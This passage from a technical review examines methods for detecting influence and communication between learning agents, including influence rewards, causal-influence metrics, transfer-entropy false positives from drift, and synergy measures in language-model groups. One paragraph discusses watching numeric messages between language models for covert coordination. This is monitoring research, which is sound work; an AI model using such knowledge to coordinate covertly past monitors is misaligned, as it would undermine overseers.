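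In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple. Agents with a different view could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples to collect, even though it had no message channel.

When Jaques and colleagues added a communication channel, they used influence to train only the part of the network that chose symbols. The part that chose actions learned only from the reward for collecting apples. They argue that symbols must then be useful to the receiver to influence it, because it can learn to ignore them otherwise. In support, they report that agents that were more influenced also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Differences in training quality could explain these correlations, which weakens the evidence. Some settings train better agents,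 which may both respond more to messages and collect more apples.

Influence was also rare, exceeding an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of steps, so a measure averaged over a whole run could easily miss it.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) split communication into two parts in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues found agents that signalled even though their messages had almost no effect on other agents' behaviour.

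Lowe and colleagues trained agents to play matrix games, in which two players each choose an action and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. Each round used a new random table, which both agents could see in full. The agents each sent one symbol and then acted at the same time. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. With random messages it was at most 0.016 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The trained agents scored far higher, and their policies looked as if one agent was announcing its moves.

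Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that no message could have any effect.

| Speaker consistency, in nats | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
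| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' messages matched their next moves just as consistently when the other agent could not receive them. This happened because the network produced messages and actions from the same internal features, and training arranged those features according to the action the agent was about to take. Even an untrained message output therefore tended to give different symbols before different actions. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, most of the relation disappeared. The receivers also had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoff table alone as from the table and message together.

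To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC. For each game, they go through the messages *m* that the sender could have sent and compute how the receiver's action probabilities π change:

$$\text{CIC} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m')\,\pi(a\mid o,m')}\right]$$

where *o* is what the receiver observes. This is the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues averaged over games, used as a test instead of a training target. Agents trained to maximise it will score well on it by design, so it is no longer independent evidence for them.

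By this formula, a message that has no effect scores zero, but the minimum for the published scores is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols. For the smallest games, this minimum is 1.386, and the average score was 1.408. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, so almost no message changed what the receiver did.

Computing CIC separately for each game matters for the same reason as in the toggle example of the previous section. Suppose a sender always announces its move truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to a given move varies from game to game. The mutual information between message and reply, pooled over many games, is therefore zero, although the receiver uses every message. Jaques and colleagues relied partly on such a pooled measure when they reported that agents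 without the influence reward hardly coordinated through messages, so they may have missed some cases where receivers used the messages.

CIC measures influence only on the receiver's next action and, like the influence reward, is zero for a sender that never varies its message. A high score also doesn't show that a behaviour spread, because a message can lead the receiver to do something different from the sender. In Cleanup, for example, a useful response to "I am cleaning the river" is to go and pick apples.

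Researchers still use measures of the sender alone. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its efficiency scores partly on message entropy. Entropy may be a sensible measure of channel traffic, but as Lowe and colleagues pointed out, it does not show whether agents are signalling or listening, since an agent that always sends the same symbol has very low entropy.

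### Deleting a message or replacing it

To test whether a channel helps agents, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one group with the channel and another without it. They advise against the simplest test, which is to switch the channel off after training and see whether performance drops. A neural network may fail on any unfamiliar input, so a receiver that suddenly gets only zeros can do worse even if the messages never contained anything useful.

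Switching messages off is still a common test. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) replaced all messages between trained agents with 0, and success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. When the agents could see only part of their grid, success fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The paper takes this as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. But with separate test episodes for each condition, distinguishing a 0.8-point difference from chance would take about 12,000 episodes per condition.

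Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, keep the terms signalling, listening and CIC but change the comparison. They study language models that pass each other internal states (long lists of numbers) instead of text. They replace the real message with nothing, a message the same sender wrote for a different problem, or one the receiver produced itself with the same amount of computation. The message for a different problem looks normal to the receiver, which avoids the problem with zeros. The difference in accuracy between the real message and no message, measured in percentage points, then splits into two parts.

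| Task and receiver | Real message against none | Other problem's message against none | Real message against other problem's |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, smaller model | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| School arithmetic, larger model | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Competition mathematics, smaller model | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics, larger model | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

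In the first row, two larger effects nearly cancel, so switching off the channel would suggest that it does nothing. In the last row, most of the 10-point gain that looks like successful communication also appears when the message is about the wrong problem. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, and the interval around the 1.88 includes zero. The −6.17 is also hard to interpret. Any message might disturb the smaller model, or a message about the wrong problem might mislead it, in which case part of the 5.17 is just the absence of that harm.

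Comparing the sender's messages with self-produced ones tests whether a second agent was needed. On school arithmetic, the smaller model scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the interval for this difference also includes zero. On competition mathematics, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own.

*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) found that messages taken from other problems change fewer of a receiver's answers than real messages do, which makes them an imperfect control. Any disturbance that changes answers will turn some wrong ones into right ones. Always picking the better of the answers given with and without a message would raise the score, but the study found about as large a rise from changes with no relevant content, such as reordering the answer options. Questions that a message "fixed" are therefore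 weak evidence that its content helped, unless the control changes answers equally often.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) returned to symbols without a fixed meaning. Pairs of language models exchanged ten bare numbers before each move in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models' moves depended measurably on numbers written by a model, but in single-round games they did not depend measurably on randomly generated numbers presented in the same way. It is reasonable to infer that the numbers from the agent that writes first influenced the other agent's move, because they vary only through random sampling from a fixed prompt and hardly anything else could connect them to that move. Influence in the opposite direction is less clear, because the second agent sees the first agent's numbers before writing its own, and the first agent also sees them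 when it moves, so they could affect both.

Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that the receivers understood a code. The numbers often repeated values from the payoff table, and a receiver might react to those alone. They found structured numbers in all four models they tested, but the effects on cooperation differed between models. They therefore advise anyone watching for covert coordination to look at messages before behaviour. This makes sense for raising an alarm, but structured messages don't by themselves show that agents are coordinating. Lowe and colleagues found the same kind of signalling where receivers ignored the messages.

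An experimenter can also write the messages. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) inserts one of two standard messages from a partner, one stressing mutual benefit and the other self-interest. It then removes the difference between the two messages from the receiver's internal activity whenever the receiver chooses a move, but not when messages are being written. This tests a particular route inside the receiver, which changing the message could not do.

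### Rewarding useful influence

Jaques and colleagues' argument that receivers will ignore useless messages assumes that receivers learn from reward which messages to ignore. But language models are already trained to respond to whatever text they are given. The 6.17-point drop in Zhang and Emu's first comparison shows a model responding to an irrelevant message and performing worse as a result. Jaques and colleagues also note that lying reduces the sender's future influence only if the agents meet repeatedly.

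Later training methods have adapted or replaced the influence reward. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) includes a causal-influence term in training, and without it a new agent needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies influence by the influenced agent's reward, so an agent is penalised for steering another into a loss. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the original reward does not depend on whether anyone benefits, and has each agent seek control over its own future instead of influence over others.

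*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) rewards a change of belief instead of a change of action. Language models play a version of Among Us, in which crewmates must identify a hidden impostor. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each crewmate whom it would vote for. A speaker earns reward when its message makes the other crewmates more certain of the true impostor. Separate training to predict the impostor from the discussion improves the models' listening. The combined method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning.

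Only one message comes between two polls, so it is reasonable to attribute the change in belief to that message, though this compares it with silence rather than with a different message. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) points out that a reward for persuasion can make agents more influential without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. Tying the reward to the true impostor also deals with this risk, but calculating that reward requires knowing the right answer, which a game provides but an operator of working agents often doesn't have.

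## Learning agents that never met but appear to influence each other

An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, even when no other agent affects it. Two agents that train in separate programs may both begin by acting at random and later settle into a habit, so their action logs drift in similar ways. Papadopoulos and Psannis found that transfer entropy with a surrogate test indicated influence between almost every pair of such agents.

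### Pairs with no possible link

Papadopoulos and Psannis used two games. In the Public Goods Game, each agent decides every round whether to contribute to a shared pot, and sees only how many agents contributed in the previous round. In the congestion game, agents move along a corridor and their payoff depends on how many arrive together. The learning agents were Q-learners, which keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Each round, a Q-learner either takes the action with the best record or explores by acting at random. The probability of exploring started at 100%, shrank by a fixed proportion every round and reached its minimum of 2% at round 7,823 of 12,000.

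The two learners in each pair came from different runs. Nothing connected the runs, so the true influence between the learners was zero and every link that the test reported was false. Each of 100 seeds (starting values for the random number generator) was used for six separate runs. From one learner per run, 20 ordered pairs were formed for each seed, for a total of 2,000 pairs per game. In the public-goods runs the learner played against an agent that never contributed, and in the congestion runs four learners played together.

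They estimated transfer entropy with one step of history. To do this, they counted how often each of the eight combinations of the receiver's next action, the receiver's current action and the source's current action occurred, then applied a standard correction for small-sample bias. For the surrogate test, they shuffled the source's actions over the whole run 200 times. The test flagged a pair if no more than nine shuffles gave a transfer entropy at least as high as the real value, which should happen for 10/201, or 4.98%, of unlinked pairs.

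The test flagged all but one of the 4,000 pairs of agents that had never met. The rate was 100% in the Public Goods Game and 99.95% in the congestion game.

### How drift turns into a link

Agents that never interact can appear linked if their behaviour changes at the same time. Suppose two agents each play 1,000 rounds in separate programs. Each contributes with probability 0.5 in the first half of the run and 0.1 in the second half, and every choice is independent. An analyst who pools all the rounds will find, on average, that each agent contributes in about 43% of the rounds in which the other contributes, but in only about 24% of the rounds in which the other does not.

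| Receiver now | Source now | Probability that the receiver contributes next |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Contributes | 0.485 |
| Contributes | Does not | 0.394 |
| Does not | Contributes | 0.394 |
| Does not | Does not | 0.194 |

The source's action helps predict the receiver's next action because both agents contributed more often in the first half. A contribution by the source therefore makes it more likely that the round comes from that half. The receiver's own current action also indicates the half, but only weakly, so the source's action still adds information. The uncertainty about the receiver's next action is 0.856 bits without the source's action and 0.835 bits with it, so the transfer entropy is 0.021 bits.

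Shuffling the source's actions over the whole run makes the source contribute in about 30% of rounds in both halves, so its actions no longer indicate whether a round is early or late. The shuffled transfer entropy averages about 0.001 bits, which is sampling noise, and would reach the real value of 0.021 bits less than once in a million shuffles. The test therefore wrongly reports a link. A longer log makes this mistake more certain, because it reduces the noise without reducing the real value.

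If the analyst instead shuffles the source's actions separately within each half, the source still contributes 50% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second. The shuffled values then also average about 0.02 bits, so the real value does not stand out from them.

A shuffle over the whole run jointly tests the assumptions that the agents are unlinked and that the source's rounds are interchangeable. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) notes that permutation tests give exact control of the error rate when the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. Drifting series break the second condition. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) calls this the "nonstationarity trap", since the surrogates are stationary by construction and the data may not be. One could therefore argue that the test is right to reject, and Papadopoulos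 and Psannis accept this. They reply that it also reports a link for 100% of pairs when a strong link exists, so its output doesn't help an investigator distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones.

Sample size doesn't explain the false positives. Among windows of equal length (4,000 rounds), the earliest still gave false-positive rates of 99.5% and 99.0% in the two games, against 3.05% and 11.8% for the latest. The agents also don't have to drift in step. The false-positive rate stayed at 100% when their schedules started at different levels or when each agent had its own rate of decay. In artificial series with no agents, every pair still gave a false positive when one series rose while the other fell. In the example above, reversing the source's drift would still leave a transfer entropy of about 0.020 bits, because a contribution would then indicate the second half.

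Holding exploration constant from the first round cut the rate to 23.5%, so the exploration schedule causes most of the problem, but learning itself also shifts behaviour. With neural networks instead of tables, the remaining rate was higher, at 44.0%, though it varied a lot between seeds.

Adding the actions of one or two other drifting agents to the conditioning set left the rate at 100%. Ignoring small values also fails to separate false links from real ones, because their values overlap. The false links had a median of 0.012 bits, and a cutoff high enough to remove them all would discard 21.7% of the real links.

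Other measures and other kinds of drift lead to the same failure. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. They used distance correlation, which is zero in theory only for independent variables. Between independent walks it averaged about 0.5, whether the walks had 50 steps or 5,000. They prove that the false-positive rate of an ordinary shuffle test approaches 100% as the walks get longer. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, who found that 70% of the mouse neurons he examined correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

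### Treating the drift

The simplest remedy is to discard the period when the agents change most. Papadopoulos and Psannis kept only rounds 8,000 to 12,000, after exploration had reached its minimum. The false positive rate in the Public Goods Game fell to 3.05%. This is below the expected 4.98% because the learners by then contributed in only about 1% of rounds. Stationary random series with equally rare contributions gave a similar rate of 2.65%.

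In the congestion game, the rate of false links fell only to 11.8%, and waiting longer didn't help, since the rate had been 8.1% in the middle third of the run. While 95.7% of the late public-goods series passed a standard stationarity test, only 56.8% of the late congestion series did. Seeds with fewer stationary series also tended to produce more false links, though the correlation was moderate (−0.39). The congestion agents apparently kept changing after their exploration had stabilised, and Papadopoulos and Psannis did not find out why.

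Circular time shifts, which slide the whole source series in time, gave 100% and 98.2%. A shift pairs the source's early exploration with a later part of the receiver's run, so the two drifts no longer line up, just as they don't after a shuffle. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) therefore requires the shifted series to be stationary.

Another common approach is to analyse first differences, meaning the change in each agent's action from one round to the next. This gave 5.0% on 200 public-goods pairs. However, it tests whether changes in one agent's actions predict changes in another's, rather than whether the actions themselves do. It also doesn't remove every kind of drift. Yuan and Shou (2025) point out in *Permute-match tests detect significant correlations between time series despite nonstationarity* that the differences of an exponential curve form another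 exponential curve.

Since training time is known, an analyst can also condition on it. Papadopoulos and Psannis divided each run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and computed

$$T_{X\to Y\mid B} = I(Y_{t+1}; X_t\mid Y_t, B_t)$$

where *B* is the number of the block. This asks what the source adds once the analyst knows both the receiver's current action and the approximate date. They shuffled the source only within blocks, and found false-positive rates of 5.05% and 8.55%.

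They then tried the within-block shuffle alone, with the ordinary transfer entropy and the full 12,000 rounds. The rates were 5.25% and 5.50%, neither distinguishable from the expected 4.98%. Statisticians call this kind of shuffle restricted permutation, and the idea is not new. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes a method that randomises a series only at a small scale so that its trend survives. Papadopoulos and Psannis contribute a test of the shuffle on agents whose true influence is known.

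The number of blocks has little effect on the false positive rate once there are enough of them. On 200 public-goods pairs, the rate was 78% with four blocks, 16.5% with eight, and between 2% and 5.5% at every setting tried from 16 to 256.

Restricted permutation failed a later control, so it does not solve the problem. In the original comparison, the two games also differed in the number of learning agents, with one in the public-goods runs and four in the congestion runs. Prompted by a reviewer, Papadopoulos and Psannis reran the Public Goods Game with four learners, and all three main remedies then exceeded the expected rate.

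| Remedy | Public goods, one learner | Congestion, four learners | Public goods, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.80% | 8.20% |
| Condition on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |

The difference between 8.20% and 9.80% could be chance, but conditioning is clearly worse than either. Papadopoulos and Psannis attribute its poor performance in the congestion game to drift that doesn't come from the exploration schedule. This can't be the whole explanation, because blocks of time capture slow drift from any source, and the within-block shuffle used the same blocks. Something within the blocks must affect the conditional measure more than it affects the shuffle.

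The within-block shuffle also fails under fast drift. Its false-positive rate rose to 31.75% in artificial series whose probabilities changed noticeably within a block, so choosing a block length requires some idea of how quickly the agents change. Surrogates that follow the trend more closely might help. *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) uses surrogates that keep the local mean and variance of the original series, but Papadopoulos and Psannis did not test this type on agents.

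### Finding links that do exist

Papadopoulos and Psannis also added real links to their unlinked pairs, because a test that never reported a link would have no false positives. In each round the receiver copied the source's previous action with probability *c*, and otherwise kept its own. The table gives the share of 200 public-goods pairs in which each method reported a link.

| Probability of copying | No treatment | Drop early rounds | Condition on time | Shuffle within blocks |
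|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

When the receiver copied 4% of the time, the within-block shuffle found 82.5% of the links and conditioning found 58.0%. The gap was similar in the congestion game, at 89.0% against 61.0%. Both methods used the same pairs and rounds, so comparing them is fair. Comparing them with dropping early rounds is less fair, because a source that hardly ever contributes gives the receiver little to copy that the receiver wouldn't have done anyway. Even the best method missed most links when the receiver copied 2% of the time, so failing to find a link after 12,000 rounds doesn't show that two agents are independent.

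The order of the two methods reversed for slow influence. Papadopoulos and Psannis put two learners in one game with three agents that ignored everything they observed and contributed less and less often on a fixed schedule. These three agents could affect the learners through the public count of contributions, but they could not affect each other. The untreated test still reported a link between them in 100% of pairs, so it also fails for agents in the same run. Dropping the early rounds reduced this to 3.50%, and shuffling within blocks reduced it to 6.67%, with neither rate clearly different from 4.98%. Dropping the early rounds detected 57.5% of the real links from these agents to the learners, while shuffling within blocks detected 43.2%. Shuffling detected fewer because the influence came through a slow decline in contributions, which is preserved in the shuffled surrogates and so doesn't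 count as evidence of a link.

This weakness matters for research on spread because when a habit passes gradually through a population, each agent's use of it drifts from rare to common. Shuffling over the whole run would flag this drift whether or not the agents were connected, but shuffling within blocks may discard it even when they were connected.

### Comparing whole runs

*Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series* (Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues, 2014) describes how an analyst with many repetitions of an experiment can address this problem by pooling data across them at the same moment instead of over time. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried this with 50 runs per test in the Public Goods Game and 30 in the congestion game. The method flagged one of 30 unlinked pairs in the first game and two of 30 in the second. These rates are far below 100%,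 but there were too few tests to rank the method against less demanding remedies.

Yuan and Shou analyse a test that swaps whole runs between two agents that start afresh in each of *n* runs. The analyst measures how strongly the agents' series correlate within each run, averages the results, and compares that average with the averages obtained by pairing the first agent's series with the second agent's series from other runs. Every series keeps its drift, so drift alone can't make the true pairing stand out. The smallest possible p-value is 1/*n*!, which is 0.17 for three runs and 0.04 for four. Yuan and Shou show that it can fall to 1/*n*ⁿ, or 0.04 for three runs, if each of one agent's series correlates most strongly with the other agent's series from the same run.

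A developer can usually restart a set of software agents many times, whereas biologists often have only three or four animals. However, the swap does not rule out a common cause, such as a test server that slows down at a random time in each run.

Randomisation can also deal with that problem. If the experimenter generates one of the series by a known random rule, such as a coin flip that decides which messages get through, The Transmitter recommends redrawing the whole series many times by the same rule and comparing the real result with the results from the redrawn series. The comparison stays valid however much the agents drift and, like any intervention, it rules out a common cause.

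### What probably carries over to language-model agents

Papadopoulos and Psannis tested tabular and neural-network Q-learners and a simple agent with continuous actions, but no language models. The failure also appeared in their artificial series, which involved no learning, so it should occur wherever two agents' habits both change during a log. Language-model agents have at least three likely sources of such change, but the size of the resulting error is unknown.

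A model's behaviour can change as its context fills up during a session. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far language models moved from a reference model's behaviour over many turns, and found that the gap levelled off. Dropping the early turns from the analysis might therefore help. But the frequency of a particular action can change even when the average gap is stable, so the analyst would still have to check the action under study.

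Tasks also have phases. Coding agents tend to read files first, then edit, then run tests. Two agents working on unrelated codebases would both run tests mostly towards the end, so shuffling one agent's actions across the whole session could produce a false sign of influence. Shuffling within blocks that match that agent's phases should work better than shuffling within blocks of equal length.

Model updates are a third source. If a vendor replaces the model behind all the agents, their behaviour may change at the same time. An operator who knows the date of the update can start a new block there, but an unannounced update would leave a sudden, shared change in behaviour inside a block.

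Short logs would make the within-block shuffle harder to use. Papadopoulos and Psannis had 375 rounds in each of their 32 blocks, but a log of 320 messages split into 32 blocks would have only ten messages in each. For the ten agents that began to skip slow tests, most blocks would contain only commands with the flag or only commands without it. Shuffling identical entries changes nothing, so the test would rarely detect influence between any pair, even if every agent had copied the first.

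Before trusting a link between two agents in the same session, an operator can run the same analysis, as a control, on pairs of agents from sessions that had no contact. If the analysis flags many more than 5% of those pairs, the links it reports within a session are not evidence of influence.

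## Groups of language models guessing a number without talking

Transfer entropy usually compares agents two at a time, so it can miss structure that exists only across a group, such as a division of labour. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for this kind of structure in groups of ten language models playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, all the agents get the same feedback, either "too high" or "too low". They can't send messages or see each other's guesses, and they aren't told how many players there are.

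Agents that all react the same way do badly at this game. In a web summary of the study, Riedl gives the example of ten agents with a target of 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, so the group alternates between the two. The group can win if five agents stay at 5 while the other five move to 6.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of these prompts:

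- Plain: the rules, plus advice to guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback still allows.
- Persona: the same, plus a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- Theory of mind: a persona, plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what other people think.)

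The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups won. Riedl's main question was whether they changed how the agents' guesses fitted together.

### Splitting information into redundancy and synergy

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

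Redundancy and synergy are, as before, what each source gives by itself and what they give only jointly, and unique information is what just one of them gives. Mutual information provides three measurements, one for each source alone and one for both together. That isn't enough to fix four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of them. A common choice, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out, is to take the smaller of the two single-source values as the redundancy:

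$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

The other three parts then follow by subtraction. The table applies this rule to four small systems built from fair coins, with values in bits.

| System | Each source alone | Both together | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: the target is 1 if two separate coins differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy: both sources and the target show one coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
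| AND: the target is 1 if two separate coins are both 1 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Pair: the target is the full record of two separate coins | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The whole bit is synergy with XOR, as in the earlier example of three agents, and redundancy with the copy, because either source alone is enough. The unique information is zero in all four rows.

Different definitions agree on XOR and the copy but not always on other systems. Riedl and Rosas also describe a definition of synergy based on how much one could disclose about the target without revealing anything about either source. It gives 0.311 bits for AND instead of 0.5. In the last row of the table, the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, even though each coin supplies its own half of the record and so would be expected to provide one bit of unique information. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can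 report redundancy between unrelated sources.

### Three tests on a group

Before running the tests, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two bins, low and high. The tests measure how well the agents' current states predict the next round.

*Pairwise synergy*, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, takes two agents' current states as the sources and their joint next state as the target:

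$$I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t};\,(X_{i,t+1},X_{j,t+1})) = \text{Red}+\text{Un}_i+\text{Un}_j+\text{Syn}$$

The group's score is the median synergy over all 45 pairs. Riedl mainly used Williams and Beer's own definition of redundancy, which takes the smaller contribution for each value of the target and then averages them. Riedl used the simpler minimum as a check.

Agents can get a positive score without interacting. Suppose two unconnected agents each keep their last state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switch. Each agent's state gives 0.53 bits about the pair's next state, and both together give 1.06 bits. As in the last row of the table, half of the total counts as redundancy and half as synergy. Williams and Beer's definition gives the same split. No single agent carries all the information about the pair's future, as Riedl says, but this would be true of any two agents with habits of their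 own.

*The practical criterion* uses a single number for the whole group, *V*, which is the amount by which the group missed the target:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive score means that the group's current error provides more information about its next value than the sum of what the ten agents' contributions provide separately. Information that several agents share is subtracted once for each of them. If all ten agents moved in perfect step and each predicted the next error completely, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits, so a negative score does not show that synergy is absent. A positive score doesn't establish interaction either, because ten unconnected agents with normally distributed guesses and a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next would score about 0.59 bits before binning.

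*The triplet test* measures how much three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error, and how much of that goes beyond the best pair:

$$I_3 = I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t};V_{t+1}), \qquad G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{2}\text{ over the three pairs})$$

Riedl takes the median over all 120 triplets. High $I_3$ means that the three agents' present guesses carry a lot of information about where the group is heading. High $G_3$ means that no two of the three agents would have provided as much. In theory, neither can be negative, because adding a source never removes information. A positive value therefore means little until the analyst compares it with shuffled data.

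### What each shuffle destroys

A game is a table with one row per round and one column per agent. Riedl describes the following ways of shuffling it.

| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Within rows: in each round, the agents swap guesses at random | The group's total in every round | Any lasting link between an agent and its guesses |
| Column time shift: each agent's series slides separately | Each agent's own sequence | Which guesses came in the same round |
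| Joint block shuffle: short blocks of rounds change order, with all agents moving together | Which guesses came in the same round | Order in time beyond a block |

The row shuffle removes any roles in which some agents regularly guess low and others high, and the column shift removes any coordination in which agents take turns or compensate for each other from round to round.

Riedl's main text describes the column shift, but the appendix describes the joint block shuffle for the same purpose. The choice changes the result for the two unconnected agents that tend to keep their last state. Column shifts preserve that tendency, so the shuffled synergy stays at about 0.53 bits and the real value isn't clearly higher. The block shuffle removes most of the tendency by reordering short blocks, so the shuffled synergy falls and the unconnected agents look synergistic. A significant result against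 the block shuffle may therefore show only that agents' guesses depend on their own earlier guesses.

Riedl also removed straight-line trends from each agent's guesses, which corrects for steady drift but not for oscillation or habit. As a further precaution, Riedl used a baseline of simulated agents that only search by halving the range. Removing what this baseline predicts should take out much of the pattern that comes from everyone following the same feedback. The baseline is a better control for coordination than removing trends, though real agents that follow the feedback in their own ways will still differ from it.

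### How short games distort the measures

Games end when a group hits the target, and 23% of Riedl's groups finished before the tenth round. With so few observations, plug-in estimates, which count how often each combination occurs, show information where there is none.

George Miller worked out in 1955 that a plug-in entropy is too low by about (*K* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) bits, where *K* is the number of possible outcomes and *N* the number of observations. Applying this to each entropy in the transfer entropy with one step of history gives an upward bias of about

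$$\frac{k_Y(k_Y-1)(k_X-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

where *k* is the number of states each agent can have. For two states and 20 observed transitions this is 2/27.7 = 0.07 bits. That is a quarter of the 0.278 bits that a receiver copying its source with probability 0.8 would produce, and here it appears without any copying.

Finer coding makes this much worse. With ten symbols per agent, there are 1,000 combinations of the receiver's next symbol, its current symbol and the source's current symbol, but only 20 transitions. The formula gives 29 bits, but a ten-symbol agent can't hold more than 3.3, so the approximation has broken down. Calculated directly for randomly chosen symbols, the plug-in estimate averages about 1.0 bits when the agents have no connection and about 1.2 bits when the receiver copies the source perfectly. Nearly every combination of current symbols occurs only once, so the next symbol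 looks fully determined in both cases. Shuffling doesn't solve the problem, because nearly a fifth of shuffles would match even the perfect copier's estimate.

This is why Riedl used only two bins, but the bias is still large compared with the effects. Three agents have eight joint states, so estimating $I_3$ from 20 transitions biases it upward by about 0.25 bits, and its maximum is only 1 bit. The practical criterion is biased downward by about 0.32 bits, because it subtracts ten inflated terms from a single inflated term. The criterion's typical value in the experiment was 0.073 bits, after subtracting the median of the shuffles and removing time trends.

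Riedl reduced the bias by adding half an imaginary observation to every combination, which is called Jeffreys smoothing. For a table of 16 combinations and 20 real observations, this adds eight imaginary ones, which pulls the estimate strongly towards no relationship. Comparing the estimate with those from shuffled games of the same length removes much of the remaining bias, because those estimates are biased in the same way. But using only two bins discards a lot of information, so an agent that moves from 7 to 40 can look the same as one that moves from 7 to 8.

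### Synergy under all three prompts

Riedl found evidence of synergy with every prompt, but how strong the evidence was for each prompt depended on the test. The table below shows the share of groups with significant pairwise synergy and the p-values for whether the typical group scored higher than its shuffled games.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, trends removed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
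| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy, three bins, trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy, three bins, simulated searchers removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

With two bins and trends removed, pairwise synergy was only marginally significant for the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.099), so the web summary's claim that this prompt raised emergence capacity is hard to reconcile with the two-bin results. Riedl gives more weight to the last row, because the simulated searchers are the stricter control, and concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups had synergy beyond following feedback. That might be right, but the p-value of 0.025 is one of several conflicting results, and it would not be significant after correcting for testing three prompts.

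The triplet test separated the prompts most clearly. Riedl and Rosas report that $I_3$, divided by the entropy of the group's error, was clearly above its shuffled level in the theory-of-mind groups (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴) and indistinguishable from zero in the others. $G_3$ was significant in about 20% of groups overall, but it was lower with the theory-of-mind prompt than with the plain one. So with the theory-of-mind prompt, three agents carried more information about the group's next error, but less of that information was available only from all three together.

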